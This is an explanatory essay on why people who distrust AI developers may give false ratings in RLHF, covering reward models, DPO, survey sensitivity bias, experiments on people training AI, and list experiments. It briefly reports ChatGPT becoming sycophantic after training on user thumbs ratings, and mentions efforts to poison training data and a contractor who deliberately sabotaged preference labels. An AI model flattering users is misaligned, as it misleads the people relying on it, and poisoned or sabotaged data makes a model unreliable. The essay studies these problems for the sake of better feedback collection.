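# Strategic misreporting by people who distrust the AI system collecting their feedback

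## How human feedback trains AI systems, and what counts as misreporting

AI developers rely on people to judge which of a model's outputs are good. A *developer* here is any organisation that collects such feedback and uses it to train or adjust an AI system. Much of this feedback goes into *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which the developer infers people's preferences from their judgements and then trains a model to score well on those inferred preferences. The method depends on people reporting what they think, but someone who distrusts the developer may have reasons to alter a rating slightly, skip it, or give the opposite of their real opinion. *Strategic misreporting* means giving a report that differs from one's true view in order to change what the developer learns or does.

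### From one choice to a trained model

A person reads a question and two answers and picks one. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgements of AI models. The question is who the president of South Africa is. One model answered just "Jacob Zuma". Another model answered Cyril Ramaphosa, with a note that political positions change and a suggestion to check a recent source. The person preferred the Ramaphosa answer. The comparison records the question, the preferred answer and the rejected one, but not the reason for the choice. The person may simply have liked the longer answer.

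From thousands of such records the developer fits a *reward model*, which takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that people tend to prefer. The usual link between those numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answer A has reward $r_A$ and answer B has reward $r_B$, then

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

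Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Developers observe people's choices and use the formula to solve for the rewards. If 60 out of 100 people pick A, the reward gap must be ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. An even split gives a gap of zero, and a 90–10 split gives about 2.2. Liu and colleagues point out that only gaps matter, because adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change any of the probabilities.

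*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern that later work followed. The team hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, which yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. They fitted a reward model to rankings on about 33,000 prompts, then used it for reinforcement learning. In that stage, the language model produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. This stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. Because the reward model replaced the labelers, their earlier reports, true or not, shaped answers they never saw. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned the model to the "stated preferences" of a specific group, mostly their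 labelers and researchers.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO defines the reward using the language model's own probabilities. An answer's implied reward is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the model's probability of producing it and a fixed reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the question. That term is the same for A and B, so it cancels in the gap between their rewards. Training becomes an ordinary classification problem of raising the probability of the winner relative to the loser. DPO is simpler to run, but it still relies on Bradley-Terry and the same recorded choices, so it offers no protection against false ones.

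Human comparisons are no longer the only source of reward. When software can check an answer, such as by testing whether a program runs, developers can train on the result. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, concede that this could make human feedback less central over time, but argue that it remains central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation, where people still decide what counts as acceptable. The training data for GPT-5.6, a 2026 model from OpenAI, still included material that users and human trainers provided or generated.

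### Who reports, and what they have at stake

A *respondent* is anyone who gives a report. Respondents take part as workers, customers or members of the public, and they can lose quite different things by answering.

*Labelers* are people paid to compare or rate a model's outputs. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Pay varies widely. For the dataset behind *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a vendor paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* records low wages, sudden loss of access to work and unclear evaluation metrics among US data workers. A labeler's immediate concern is getting the next assignment, so if someone checks the labels, the safe answer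 is the one the checker expects. Labelers also have some influence over the model. If 40 people supply the data, each contributes a fortieth of it on average, which is enough to tempt someone with strong opinions about how the model should behave to misreport.

Users give feedback by rating responses, by choosing between two responses, or simply by carrying on with what they were doing. In April 2025 OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal in training, then had to withdraw the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the company's early assessment that user feedback had helped weaken the signal that had limited sycophancy. Those users may not have misreported anything, but the episode shows that clicks can affect the model. A user gains little from any one click,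 perhaps a slightly better assistant months later, and can lose privacy, since the developer may collect the conversation along with the rating. Anthropic, for instance, lists conversations that users submit as feedback among its sources of training data. The easiest response for a wary user is to rate nothing, and then the developer hears only from people who are less wary.

*Surveyed publics* answer questions about how AI systems ought to behave in general. In the PRISM survey, for example, 1,500 English-speaking participants in 75 countries described, in their own words, the principles an AI model should always follow. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses their answers, which averaged 40 words. People rarely risk their jobs by answering a survey like this. They can gain some say over how a widely used system handles politics, religion or sex, but they can be harmed if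 an unpopular opinion gets out with their name on it.

### Misreporting and what resembles it

Whether a report is false depends on what the developer asked for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for labelers that developers tend to conflate. Labelers may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers don't have time to consider. They may provide independent evidence, about a fact or about what their community thinks. Or they may have some authority to decide, as a representative sample of the people the system will affect. Suppose a labeler finds a joke harmless but marks it as a breach of company policy. The label is honest if the task was to apply the policy, but false if the task was to give a personal opinion. If developers leave the role vague, some labelers will give wrong labels without meaning to deceive anyone.

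*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) defines misreporting formally. Each labeler has a true reward function, and a truthful labeler chooses between responses at random, with the Bradley-Terry probabilities that this function implies. A strategic labeler instead uses the probabilities of some other function, picked because it pulls the trained model in a direction the labeler likes. The definition covers a pattern of choices, which seems right, because a single choice is very weak evidence of misreporting. When the rewards of two responses differ by 0.41, an honest labeler picks the less-preferred one 40% of the time.

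The strategic labeler in this model trusts the developer, because a labeler has reason to exaggerate only if they expect the developer to train on the answers more or less as announced. Such misreporting for gain calls for rules under which exaggeration gains nothing. Misreporting from distrust can produce identical labels, but it starts from the belief that the announcement is unreliable, and a better rule does little to influence someone who doubts that the developer will follow it.

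Careless people produce false labels without trying to influence what the model learns. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several of OpenAI's contractors lost their work for having an AI do it. Using AI this way deliberately breaks the rules, but the purpose is to save effort. Much unreliable feedback is not even deliberate. Ghafouri and colleagues found a person in PRISM who had rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which someone had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart, and judged that in 25 of them the person had no real preference to report. Inattention did not fully explain the inconsistency, which persisted among people who passed attention checks. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's recorded choices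 and found that 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Inconsistency is therefore weak evidence of lying, and a person with a settled reason to lie might well be more consistent than an honest one.

Honest labelers can disagree because a comparison may have no single right answer. The labelers Ouyang and colleagues hired agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports 63% for Anthropic's. Some disagreement comes from differences in values or taste. One reader wants detail that another finds tiresome, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one labeler and emotionally supportive to another. Chance also causes disagreement. Two people with the same reward function, choosing independently between answers whose rewards differ by 0.41, would agree only 52% of the time. A developer who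 treats the minority as liars will discard honest opinions and teach the remaining labelers to guess the majority's answer.

Attacks by outsiders are a different problem. Someone who opens a thousand accounts to flood a system with false ratings is not trying to be understood, and a promise of confidentiality would not make them answer honestly. Researchers usually model such attacks as an adversary who corrupts some fraction of the data, and they look for training methods that still work in the worst case. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish that work from their own, in which labelers have real preferences and respond to incentives. Distrustful respondents also have real preferences, which they would have reported to someone else.

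### What people distrust

*Distrust* is a person's belief that the developer will expose their answer, use it against their interests, or break its own stated rules. This belief can change the person's answer even if it is mistaken.

Distrust of confidentiality is the fear that the wrong person will read an answer. For example, an employee uses her work account to ask an assistant about joining a union, then gives its frank answer a thumbs-down because her manager might see the rating. Such fears have some basis. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive, to improve OpenAI's models. Even if a company keeps its promises, a user who believes them could reasonably worry and hold something back. Anthropic states in a notice that it does not use personal data in its training material to build profiles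 of people or to sell to others, but the same notice lists circumstances in which it may disclose personal data, including legal demands and corporate mergers.

Distrust of use is suspicion about the purpose an answer will serve. For example, a translator comparing two machine translations might suspect that her choices will train her replacement, and mark the clumsier one as better. A Chinese-language article on data workers, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), describes a woman, identified by the pseudonym Katya, who lost her content marketing work to AI and then took a job producing training data through Mercor, a company that sells such data. Nobody told her whose model she was training or why. Managers spoke only of "the client", and the project ended within days. Most of the workers in the article asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. Nothing in Katya's account suggests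 that she falsified her work, and she says she liked it. But a worker in her position has to guess what the work is for, and she had good reason to suspect a bad purpose.

Raters who distrust the stated rules suspect that the developer will not run the process as described. For example, a platform might tell raters that there are no wrong answers, then drop those who disagree with the majority too often without telling them why. A rater who has seen colleagues dropped starts to report the answer she expects most people to give. Coyne's roles help explain how this can happen without bad faith. Instructions that ask for a personal opinion treat the rater as a source of evidence or authority, while a check against the designers' own labels treats her as an extension of the designers. A developer can easily use both, and the rater then has to work out which one determines whether she keeps her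 job.

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that the probability of a choice depends only on the reward gap. It has no term for who is asking, why, or what the respondent expects to happen next. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, objects that feedback is "elicited through a mechanism, not passively observed", and behavioural experiments suggest that people do adapt their feedback to what they think a system will do with it. Suppose that 70 people in 100 prefer A, but ten of those pick B because they are afraid of how A would look. The recorded split is then 60 to 40, and the fitted gap is 0.41 when it should be 0.85. The dataset is indistinguishable from one in which everybody told the truth and 40 people preferred B. Random errors tend to average out as the data grow, but a shared fear shifts every answer it affects in the same direction, so collecting ten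 times as many comparisons from the same people would not reduce the error.

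## Judging whether people are likely to misreport

A developer can seldom check whether a stated preference is true, because only the respondent knows. But the developer can examine whether the situation gives people a reason to lie. Survey researchers have worked on the same problem for about seventy years, with questions about drug use, racism and vote buying. Most of what they have learned applies to AI feedback, with one important exception.

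### What makes a question sensitive

*Sensitivity bias* is the gap between the share of people who give an answer when asked directly and the share for whom it is true, caused by the question being sensitive. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that it affects a respondent's answer only if four conditions all hold:

1. The respondent has somebody in mind while answering. This *social referent* may be the interviewer, a spouse within earshot, an employer, the government, or even the respondent.
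2. The respondent thinks the referent can work out the answer, exactly or roughly.
3. The respondent thinks the referent prefers a certain answer, or prefers silence.
4. The respondent thinks that failing to give the preferred answer would have a cost, such as embarrassment, a fine or violence, for themselves or for someone else.

All four depend on what the respondent believes, so a false rumour about who reads the answers can cause a lot of bias, while a real leak causes none if nobody suspects it. Distrust supplies some of these beliefs. Someone who doubts a promise of confidentiality holds the second, and someone who expects the developer to punish the wrong answer holds the fourth. But distrust alone isn't enough. A person may be sure that a company reads every rating and still answer honestly, because they don't think the company cares which pasta recipe they liked.

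When all four conditions hold, the respondent leans towards the answer the referent prefers, which gives the direction of the bias. Its size depends on how many people have something to hide. Suppose a share $p$ of respondents hold an unwelcome view, and a share $h$ of those people deny it. Then

$$\text{reported share} = p(1-h), \qquad \text{bias} = -ph.$$

Blair and colleagues found that biases are typically smaller than 10 points. This is only partly reassuring to a developer who wants to hear from minorities, because even a small bias can hide a rare view completely. If 40% of people hold a view and a quarter of them deny it, the survey will show 30%, a bias of 10 points. If only 4% hold it and all of them deny it, the bias is 4 points, but the view won't appear in the data at all.

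The theory leaves out ordinary mistakes. Someone may wrongly claim to have voted because they can't be bothered to remember, not because the question is sensitive. The theory also assumes that each person has a true answer to hide, which isn't always so with AI preferences. The PRISM participant who rated the same exchange at 10, 50 and 100 is an example.

### A labeler, a user and a resident

A contractor who labels chatbot answers as harmful or acceptable might think the model is too cautious about medicine. She finds a plain answer about drug doses acceptable, and she has in mind the reviewer who checks her work. The reviewer can see her label, so the second condition holds, and she may struggle to pay her bills if she loses the work. In a Communications Workers of America survey of 160 US data workers, 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities.

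The third condition is the most open to doubt, because she may not know what the reviewer wants. According to an internal document Cox describes, people who review other OpenAI contractors' work are not supposed to explain why they suspect someone of using AI, since that would make it easier to hide. Finishing very quickly is one warning sign. The secrecy makes sense for catching cheats, but it leaves an honest, fast worker guessing about what could get her dismissed.

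A labeler who fears dismissal will lean towards the strict reading of the guidelines or towards whatever she expects most colleagues to say. If she thinks the reviewer is cautious, she will mark an answer as harmful. Suppose that 60 labelers in 100 really prefer answer A, that everyone expects the reviewer to prefer it too, and that 10 of the other 40 therefore say they prefer A. The recorded split is 70 to 30, which the Bradley-Terry formula turns into a reward gap of 0.85 instead of 0.41, so the developer trains on data that overstates how much labelers agree. If labelers have no shared idea of what the reviewer wants, they will guess in different directions, and their false labels will look like noise.

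A user's position is different. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot why she sleeps badly and says she drinks two glasses of wine a week when she actually drinks ten. She suspects that the conversation could reach her insurer and fears a higher premium. Users in her position will understate whatever is stigmatised or expensive to admit. This harms the feedback indirectly, because she judges the advice by how well it works for her actual drinking habits, but the developer sees her rating next to the false figure. Good advice for a light drinker may get a thumbs-down because it didn't help a heavy drinker.

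She could also have left out the wine or rated nothing. Blair and colleagues note that when a subject is taboo, responding at all may be sensitive, so the bias can show up as missing answers. A user loses nothing by staying silent, whereas a labeler has to submit something to get paid. A developer should therefore expect wary users to withhold information more often than they lie, and to do both mainly in conversations about health, money, sex, work and the law.

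In surveys of the public, the direction of misreporting depends on whose reaction each person has in mind. Suppose a city council asks residents whether it should use an AI system to look for benefit fraud. One resident opposes the idea but receives benefits herself. She thinks the council wants support, can trace her answer and might reopen her case, so she says she is in favour. People living under authoritarian governments do something similar when surveys ask whether they support the regime. Her neighbour receives no benefits and has no strong opinion, but the interviewer seems to dislike AI, so he exaggerates his worries to avoid looking naive. These two false answers cancel out in the total. A third resident fills in an anonymous web form, can't think of anyone who would care about the answer, and tells the truth.

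A developer can't tell from the topic alone which way answers will lean. Blair and colleagues found that respondents to the Afrobarometer, a series of surveys in African countries, had widely different beliefs about who sponsored it. They recommend asking respondents about these beliefs in surveys or focus groups. A developer could ask labelers who they think sees their ratings, what the reviewer wants and what happens to people who disagree. Someone independent should ask these questions, because labelers who are afraid of the developer will also be afraid to answer it honestly.

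The exception mentioned at the start concerns people who are trying to change the model. The four conditions describe someone who gives the answer the referent wants. The translator in the previous section does the reverse. The developer wants her honest opinion, but she marks the clumsier translation as better because she fears training her replacement. She may not mind the developer knowing which translation she chose. To predict misreporting like hers, a developer has to ask what she wants the model to do and whether she expects her answers to affect it. Several experiments have studied people in that position.

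### People who know that a system is learning from them

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player and recruited 750 people to use it. They dropped 28 for technical problems, 50 for failing attention checks and 15 with extreme behaviour, which left 657. Each participant listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart them. The player chose the songs at random, regardless of what participants did, and only their beliefs about the player varied.

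The researchers varied those beliefs in two ways. In the incentive condition, they told half the participants that the system would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end, and told the other half that the study was about the musical tastes of the general population. In the information condition, just before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes. They told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no such information.

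Participants adapted to what they were told. In the second session, those who thought that likes and dislikes mattered used them 11.7 times on average, against 6.4 times for those who thought that listening time mattered. That is about 1.8 times as many, though the paper's abstract gives 1.9. Participants who were promised recommendations also gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who weren't, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some enjoyment to teach the system faster. The promise had a larger effect on likes and dislikes among frequent users of music services (4.7 more, against 1.5 among the rest), who presumably cared more about the recommendations.

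An obvious objection is that participants were only doing what they thought the researchers wanted, which psychologists call *experimenter demand*. Someone who hears that likes are important may take it as a request to press the button. Cen and colleagues answer with three observations:

- The promise of recommendations said nothing about how the algorithm worked, and each participant saw only one version of it, yet it changed every behaviour they measured.
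- Behaviour changed in ways that the instructions never mentioned. People who heard about listening time gave 3.0 fewer likes and dislikes than people who heard nothing, and people who expected recommendations clicked more on the player's other controls.
- Older and younger participants responded differently. Under-35s mostly skipped more songs, while older people relied more on likes and dislikes, and a shared wish to please the researchers doesn't explain why.

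These are good arguments, especially the second, but one result fits them less well. If people respond to information about the algorithm because they want better recommendations, those who expect recommendations should respond more strongly, and they didn't. Cen and colleagues found this surprising and suggest that people came to the study with a fixed idea, learned from services like Spotify, that likes are what count.

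After the sessions, the researchers asked participants whether they ever "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them. Around 47% described clearly strategic behaviour on other platforms, 28% described none, and the rest gave unclear answers. The 47% is uncertain because the question included examples of the behaviour it asked about, and because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the replies in ten runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points. The replies are more informative. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping to hear more punk. Another clicks "like" on videos they dislike and "dislike" on videos they enjoy, to stop YouTube from working out their tastes. Others use private browsing for embarrassing searches because they expect advertisements to follow.

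The participant who gave a thumbs-up to a hated song misreported out of trust. They expected the system to learn from the rating as announced, and lied so that it would learn their tastes more accurately. The embarrassing searches are closer to distrust, because those people fear what a platform will do with what it learns. The experiment gave participants no reason to distrust the music player, so it shows that people adjust their feedback to a system, but not how often they do so out of distrust.

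Studies using the *ultimatum game* reached similar conclusions when adjusting cost people money. One player proposes how to split a sum, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30% of the sum.

For *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) ran five studies in which they told some participants that their choices would train an AI to make offers. These participants changed their behaviour so that the AI would learn to make fair offers, whether or not they stood to benefit.

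The same team's earlier paper, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), gives an idea of how large the change can be. In its two experiments, participants responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from other people. A webcam icon reminded the training group that an AI was learning from them. In the first experiment, with 213 people in the analysis, the training group rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less). The test statistics imply a modest difference of roughly 0.36 standard deviations between the groups.

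People in that experiment expected to face the AI they had trained in a later session, so they may have rejected unfair offers to get better ones later. The second experiment therefore added a group who were told that only other people would face the AI they trained. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people training an AI for themselves. The differences from people who were told nothing about training were larger than in the first experiment, at roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. However, the stakes were tiny. The bonus was 5% of the earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost at most 15 cents. The experiment doesn't show whether people would give up a larger sum, such as a day's pay, to teach an AI fairness.

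In the 2024 studies, Treiman and colleagues also invited participants to play again and told them that this time no AI would learn from their choices. Those who had trained an AI before still played as if they were training one. The researchers conclude that the behaviour had become a habit. If so, a developer can't get an honest baseline just by telling people that training is over. Some participants may also have persisted because they distrusted the announcement.

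The team didn't ask people why they had changed their behaviour. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (Washington University in St. Louis), Kool suggests that the training message may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject offers that seem unfair, with little thought for the consequences. A follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), supports this with three experiments in which participants trained an AI to respond to offers that they or other people would make later. Accepting unfair offers would have paid them twice, first in the game and then in a later session, where they could have made low offers to an AI that had learned to accept them. They rejected the unfair offers anyway, which suggests that they were following intuition rather than calculating.

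Incentives that prevent misreporting by making it unprofitable should work well on someone who weighs up what they would gain. They may have much less effect on a labeler who marks down a pushy answer because pushiness annoys her and she wants AI to be polite.

How much people know about the training also matters. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) let some players choose whether an AI could train on their decisions and whether to read about how it would use them. Most agreed, and most didn't read the information. Those who agreed without reading it played like people who had never heard of any training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, brief and detailed notices had similar effects. Treiman and colleagues conclude that disclosing the training changes the data only when people engage with the information. But reading was voluntary, so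 the readers may have already cared more about fairness.

A notice about AI training in the terms of service probably changes few ratings, because hardly anyone reads it. The few who do read it may include the people who distrust the developer most, if worry makes them read more carefully. Their reports would then differ from everyone else's both because they are worried and because they know about the training, and the developer would find it hard to separate the two effects.

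Whether people report to a machine or a person may also matter. In their 2023 paper, Treiman and colleagues cite a finding by Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal that people reporting their own coin tosses cheat more readily when they report to a machine than to another person. The four conditions suggest an explanation. When no human is present, people have less reason to be embarrassed by a lie, though also less reason to be embarrassed by the truth. An automated interviewer might therefore get more honest answers about drinking but less honest ones about hours worked. The evidence is mixed, however, since participants in the 2023 experiments treated offers from an AI and from a person about the same.

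### Workers, photographers and saboteurs

Many people who produce AI feedback have reasons to be suspicious. In the Communications Workers of America survey, 52% of US data workers believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. Workers also worried about surveillance (54%) and about someone using AI to suppress free speech (47%). These figures don't measure how often workers give false ratings, and people often do honest work for employers they dislike, out of pride or because they need the job.

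The same survey suggests that bad labels can also come from inadequate training and too little time. About 87% of the workers said they regularly got tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. More than half of those who worked to an estimated time per task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. A wrong label from one of these workers could reflect distrust, haste or confusion, and it's not possible to tell which from the label alone.

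The dismissals over AI-written work that Cox reported in September 2026 have little to do with distrust. One contractor said that people lose their jobs for it "all the time". A dismissed contractor who talked to Cox had wanted "a little boost" and felt no joy in the work, which sounds like someone who wanted to get through the day. A developer who treated such cases as protest would look for a political pattern in the labels, but the patterns there would come from a chatbot.

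Cox's article also contains the clearest account of deliberate misreporting in preference data. A contractor who has worked on models for various AI companies said they sometimes chose the worst response on purpose to sabotage the training, and at other times paid no attention and chose at random. The same person therefore produced both strategic and careless labels. The contractor said they felt guilty about the work at first, which suggests opposition to AI. They may also have distrusted the companies, but nothing they said shows that they would have given honest ratings to a more trustworthy one.

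This contractor doubted that the sabotage made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating too. That may well be right for any preference that many people rate. If 70% of honest labelers would choose A, and 1% of all labelers always choose B, the share choosing A falls to 69.3%. But many comparisons get only one or two ratings, so a single saboteur may decide the recorded answer. A shared grievance would be more serious, since it could affect many labelers at once.

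Some people go further and try to damage models from outside. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, published in August 2026, describes a growing online campaign to put false or corrupted material where future AI systems will learn from it. It treats the campaign as both a protest and a security problem. Treiman and colleagues recall an earlier case, Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016 and shut down within 16 hours because users were deliberately training it to be racist and sexist. Distrust of AI companies may well motivate some campaigners. But their aim is to make the systems less useful, and most of them aren't answering a developer's questions.

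The best causal evidence from outside the laboratory comes from a study of photographers. In August 2020 the photo-sharing site Unsplash released data on 25,000 pictures for anyone to use, including to train commercial AI. It chose pictures that its editors had featured and that software had confidently tagged as nature photos. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compared photographers whose work was in the release with those whose work wasn't. The affected photographers left the site at a higher rate, and those who stayed uploaded about 40% fewer new pictures a month.

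Photographers with several pictures in the release cut back almost twice as much as those with one, and professionals reacted more than amateurs. The effect grew once powerful image generators became widely known. Activity on Instagram didn't change, so the photographers hadn't simply lost interest in photography. These patterns fit a deliberate response to the training, but Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* points out that nobody asked the photographers for their reasons.

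Esade adds that the affected photographers were three times more likely to join Unsplash's paid programme, whose licence forbids AI training. They may have objected to the use of their work or wanted to be paid for it, and the programme addressed both concerns. Neither motive is quite the same as distrust, since Unsplash's usual licence had always let anyone use the pictures commercially. The photographers also withheld material rather than falsifying it. The study is still relevant to preference data because the people who withdrew weren't a random sample. Peukert and colleagues found that the pictures uploaded to the site became less varied and less novel, mainly because the mix of contributors had changed. If wary users stop rating answers, the remaining ratings may change in the same way, even if they are all honest.

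None of this evidence isolates distrust as a cause of false answers. In the experiments, people changed their reports when they knew a system was learning, but most seem to have believed what they were told about it. The photographers' behavior shows that people hold back when they dislike how a company uses their work. One contractor deliberately sabotaged the feedback by choosing the worst answers, but that is a single case and the reasons remain unclear. Nobody appears to have published field data on how often people falsify preference ratings because they distrust the developer. This gap doesn't show that such misreporting is rare, because companies hold the relevant data and have little reason to publish it.

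A convincing test of whether distrust causes misreporting would vary trust and hold everything else constant. A developer could promise a random half of its labelers that no reviewer will see their individual ratings, keep the promise, and give both halves the same pay, tasks and time limits. If the halves then differed on sensitive questions but not on neutral ones, fear of the reviewer would be the most likely reason. The neutral questions are needed because labelers who know that nobody is checking may also get careless, which would affect their answers to both kinds of question. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, since the labelers who distrust the developer most are also the least likely to believe the promise.

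## Estimating hidden answers with list experiments

A labeler who doubts every promise of confidentiality may still tell the truth if she can see that her answer won't give her away. A *list experiment* hides individual answers by asking people only how many items on a list apply to them. A random half of them get a list that includes the sensitive item. Judith Droitcour Miller introduced the method in 1984 to study drug use, and political scientists now prefer it to other indirect ways of asking sensitive questions.

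### Asking for a count

Suppose a developer wants to know how many of its labelers have given false ratings because they distrust it. It divides 1,000 labelers at random into two groups of 500 and shows one group a short list:

> How many of these statements are true of you? Please give only the number, and don't tell us which ones.
>
> - I have told a friend or relative about this work.
> - I usually listen to music while I work.
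> - I have read a printed newspaper in the past week.
> - I play a musical instrument.

The other group sees the same four *control items* and one more, with all five in random order:

> - In the past month, I gave a false rating because I was worried about how the company would use a true one.

Chance decided who saw which list, so the two groups should contain about the same proportion of musicians and newspaper readers. Any difference between their average counts should therefore come from the added item. The estimated share of labelers for whom it is true is

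$$\hat p = \bar Y_{\text{long}} - \bar Y_{\text{short}},$$

where each $\bar Y$ is the average count for one list. If the averages are 2.15 and 1.80, the estimate is 0.35, or 35% of labelers.

EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of political scientists, describes a 1997 study in which researchers asked Americans how many things on a list made them angry or upset. The short list had three items, including petrol taxes and athletes' salaries, and the long one added a black family moving in next door. The average count was 1.95 for the short list and 2.37 for the long one, a difference that implies the prospect of black neighbours upset 42% of respondents.

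The labelers' sensitive item specifies both an act, giving false ratings, and a reason, distrust. So someone who marked down answers to push the model towards her own politics can honestly leave it out of her count, as can someone who clicked at random to finish early. If the item mentioned only false ratings, the 35% would include people like these as well as those who acted out of distrust. A developer who wants to measure these behaviors too needs separate items, such as having rated answers without reading them, each in its own list.

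### The cost in precision

The estimate of 35% is much less certain than it looks. If the counts in both groups have a standard deviation of 0.9, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9^2}{500}+\frac{0.9^2}{500}} \approx 0.057,$$

or 5.7 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 46%. If the developer had asked all 1,000 labelers directly and 35% had said yes, the standard error would have been only 1.5 points.

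Blair and colleagues calculated the same penalty using averages from published studies. With 2,000 people, a list experiment has a standard error of 4.1 points and a direct question 1.1, which makes the list about 14 times as variable. A researcher would need 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000. Their formula shows where the noise comes from. When half of $N$ people see each list, the variance of the estimate is

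$$V_{\text{list}} = \frac{p(1-p) + 4V_0 + 4C}{N-1}.$$

Here $p$ is the true share, $V_0$ is the variance of the count of control items, and $C$ is the covariance between that count and the sensitive answer. With $p = 0.5$ and the average values in their data ($V_0 = 0.75$ and $C = 0.025$), the three terms are 0.25, 3 and 0.1. So nearly 90% of the variance comes from the control items, which the researcher isn't interested in.

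That price is worth paying only if people would give very misleading answers to a direct question. A common measure of total error, the mean squared error, adds the variance to the square of the bias. A list experiment without bias has the smaller total error when

$$\text{bias}^2 > V_{\text{list}} - V_{\text{direct}}.$$

With 1,000 people the right-hand side is about 0.0031, so the bias of the direct question must exceed 5.6 percentage points, or 3.9 with 2,000 people. These thresholds come from the *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, which correct eleven statements in the original article without changing its conclusions.

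Detecting concealment takes more data than estimating how many people have something to conceal. With 1,000 people, comparing the list with the direct question would have an 80% chance of detecting the bias only if it exceeded 16 percentage points. Comparing groups is even harder. A developer with 2,000 labelers would probably miss a difference between new and experienced ones unless it exceeded 20 points. The method is useless for a team as small as the roughly 40 contractors Ouyang and colleagues hired, because two groups of 20 would give a standard error of about 28 points.

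Researchers can recover some of the lost precision in several ways. In a *double list experiment*, everyone answers two lists with different control items, and the sensitive item appears on just one of them, chosen at random. This roughly halves the variance. Researchers can also ask everyone directly and use the list only for people who don't admit to the behaviour, which cut the variance by 12% to 50% in published applications. One team cut it by 88% by using official vote totals, but a developer has no official record of whether its labelers answered sincerely.

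### Choosing the other items

The estimate is unbiased only if two assumptions hold. *No design effect* means that adding the sensitive item doesn't change how people answer the control items. This assumption would fail if a labeler read the item about false ratings, became worried and reported a lower number to be safe. *No liars* means that everyone for whom the sensitive item is true counts it, and nobody else does.

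The second assumption is doubtful for people at the ends of the scale. Imai (2015), in *Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, sets out every combination of answers that could lie behind each count. On the labelers' long list, a 3 could mean three control items, or two control items and a false rating. A 5 can only mean that all five items are true, so a labeler who has given false ratings and for whom all four control items are true has to confess or lie. A zero shows that a labeler has not given false ratings, so she has no reason to avoid it. On a list where denying the sensitive item is the embarrassing answer, people would have a reason to avoid zero.

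Researchers can keep these situations rare by mixing common and uncommon control items. Suppose that 90% of labelers have told someone about the work, 50% listen to music, 30% read a newspaper and 10% play an instrument. The average short count is then 1.8. If the four facts are unrelated, all four will apply to only about 1.4% of labelers. *Unraveling honest responding*, a systematic review of ways to reduce this kind of bias, similarly recommends that half the control items be likely to apply and half unlikely.

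Choosing control items that rarely go together also helps, because the counts then vary less from person to person. But if they vary too little, the counts no longer hide individual answers. For example, if exactly two control items were true of each respondent, anyone who reported three would reveal that the sensitive item was true of them.

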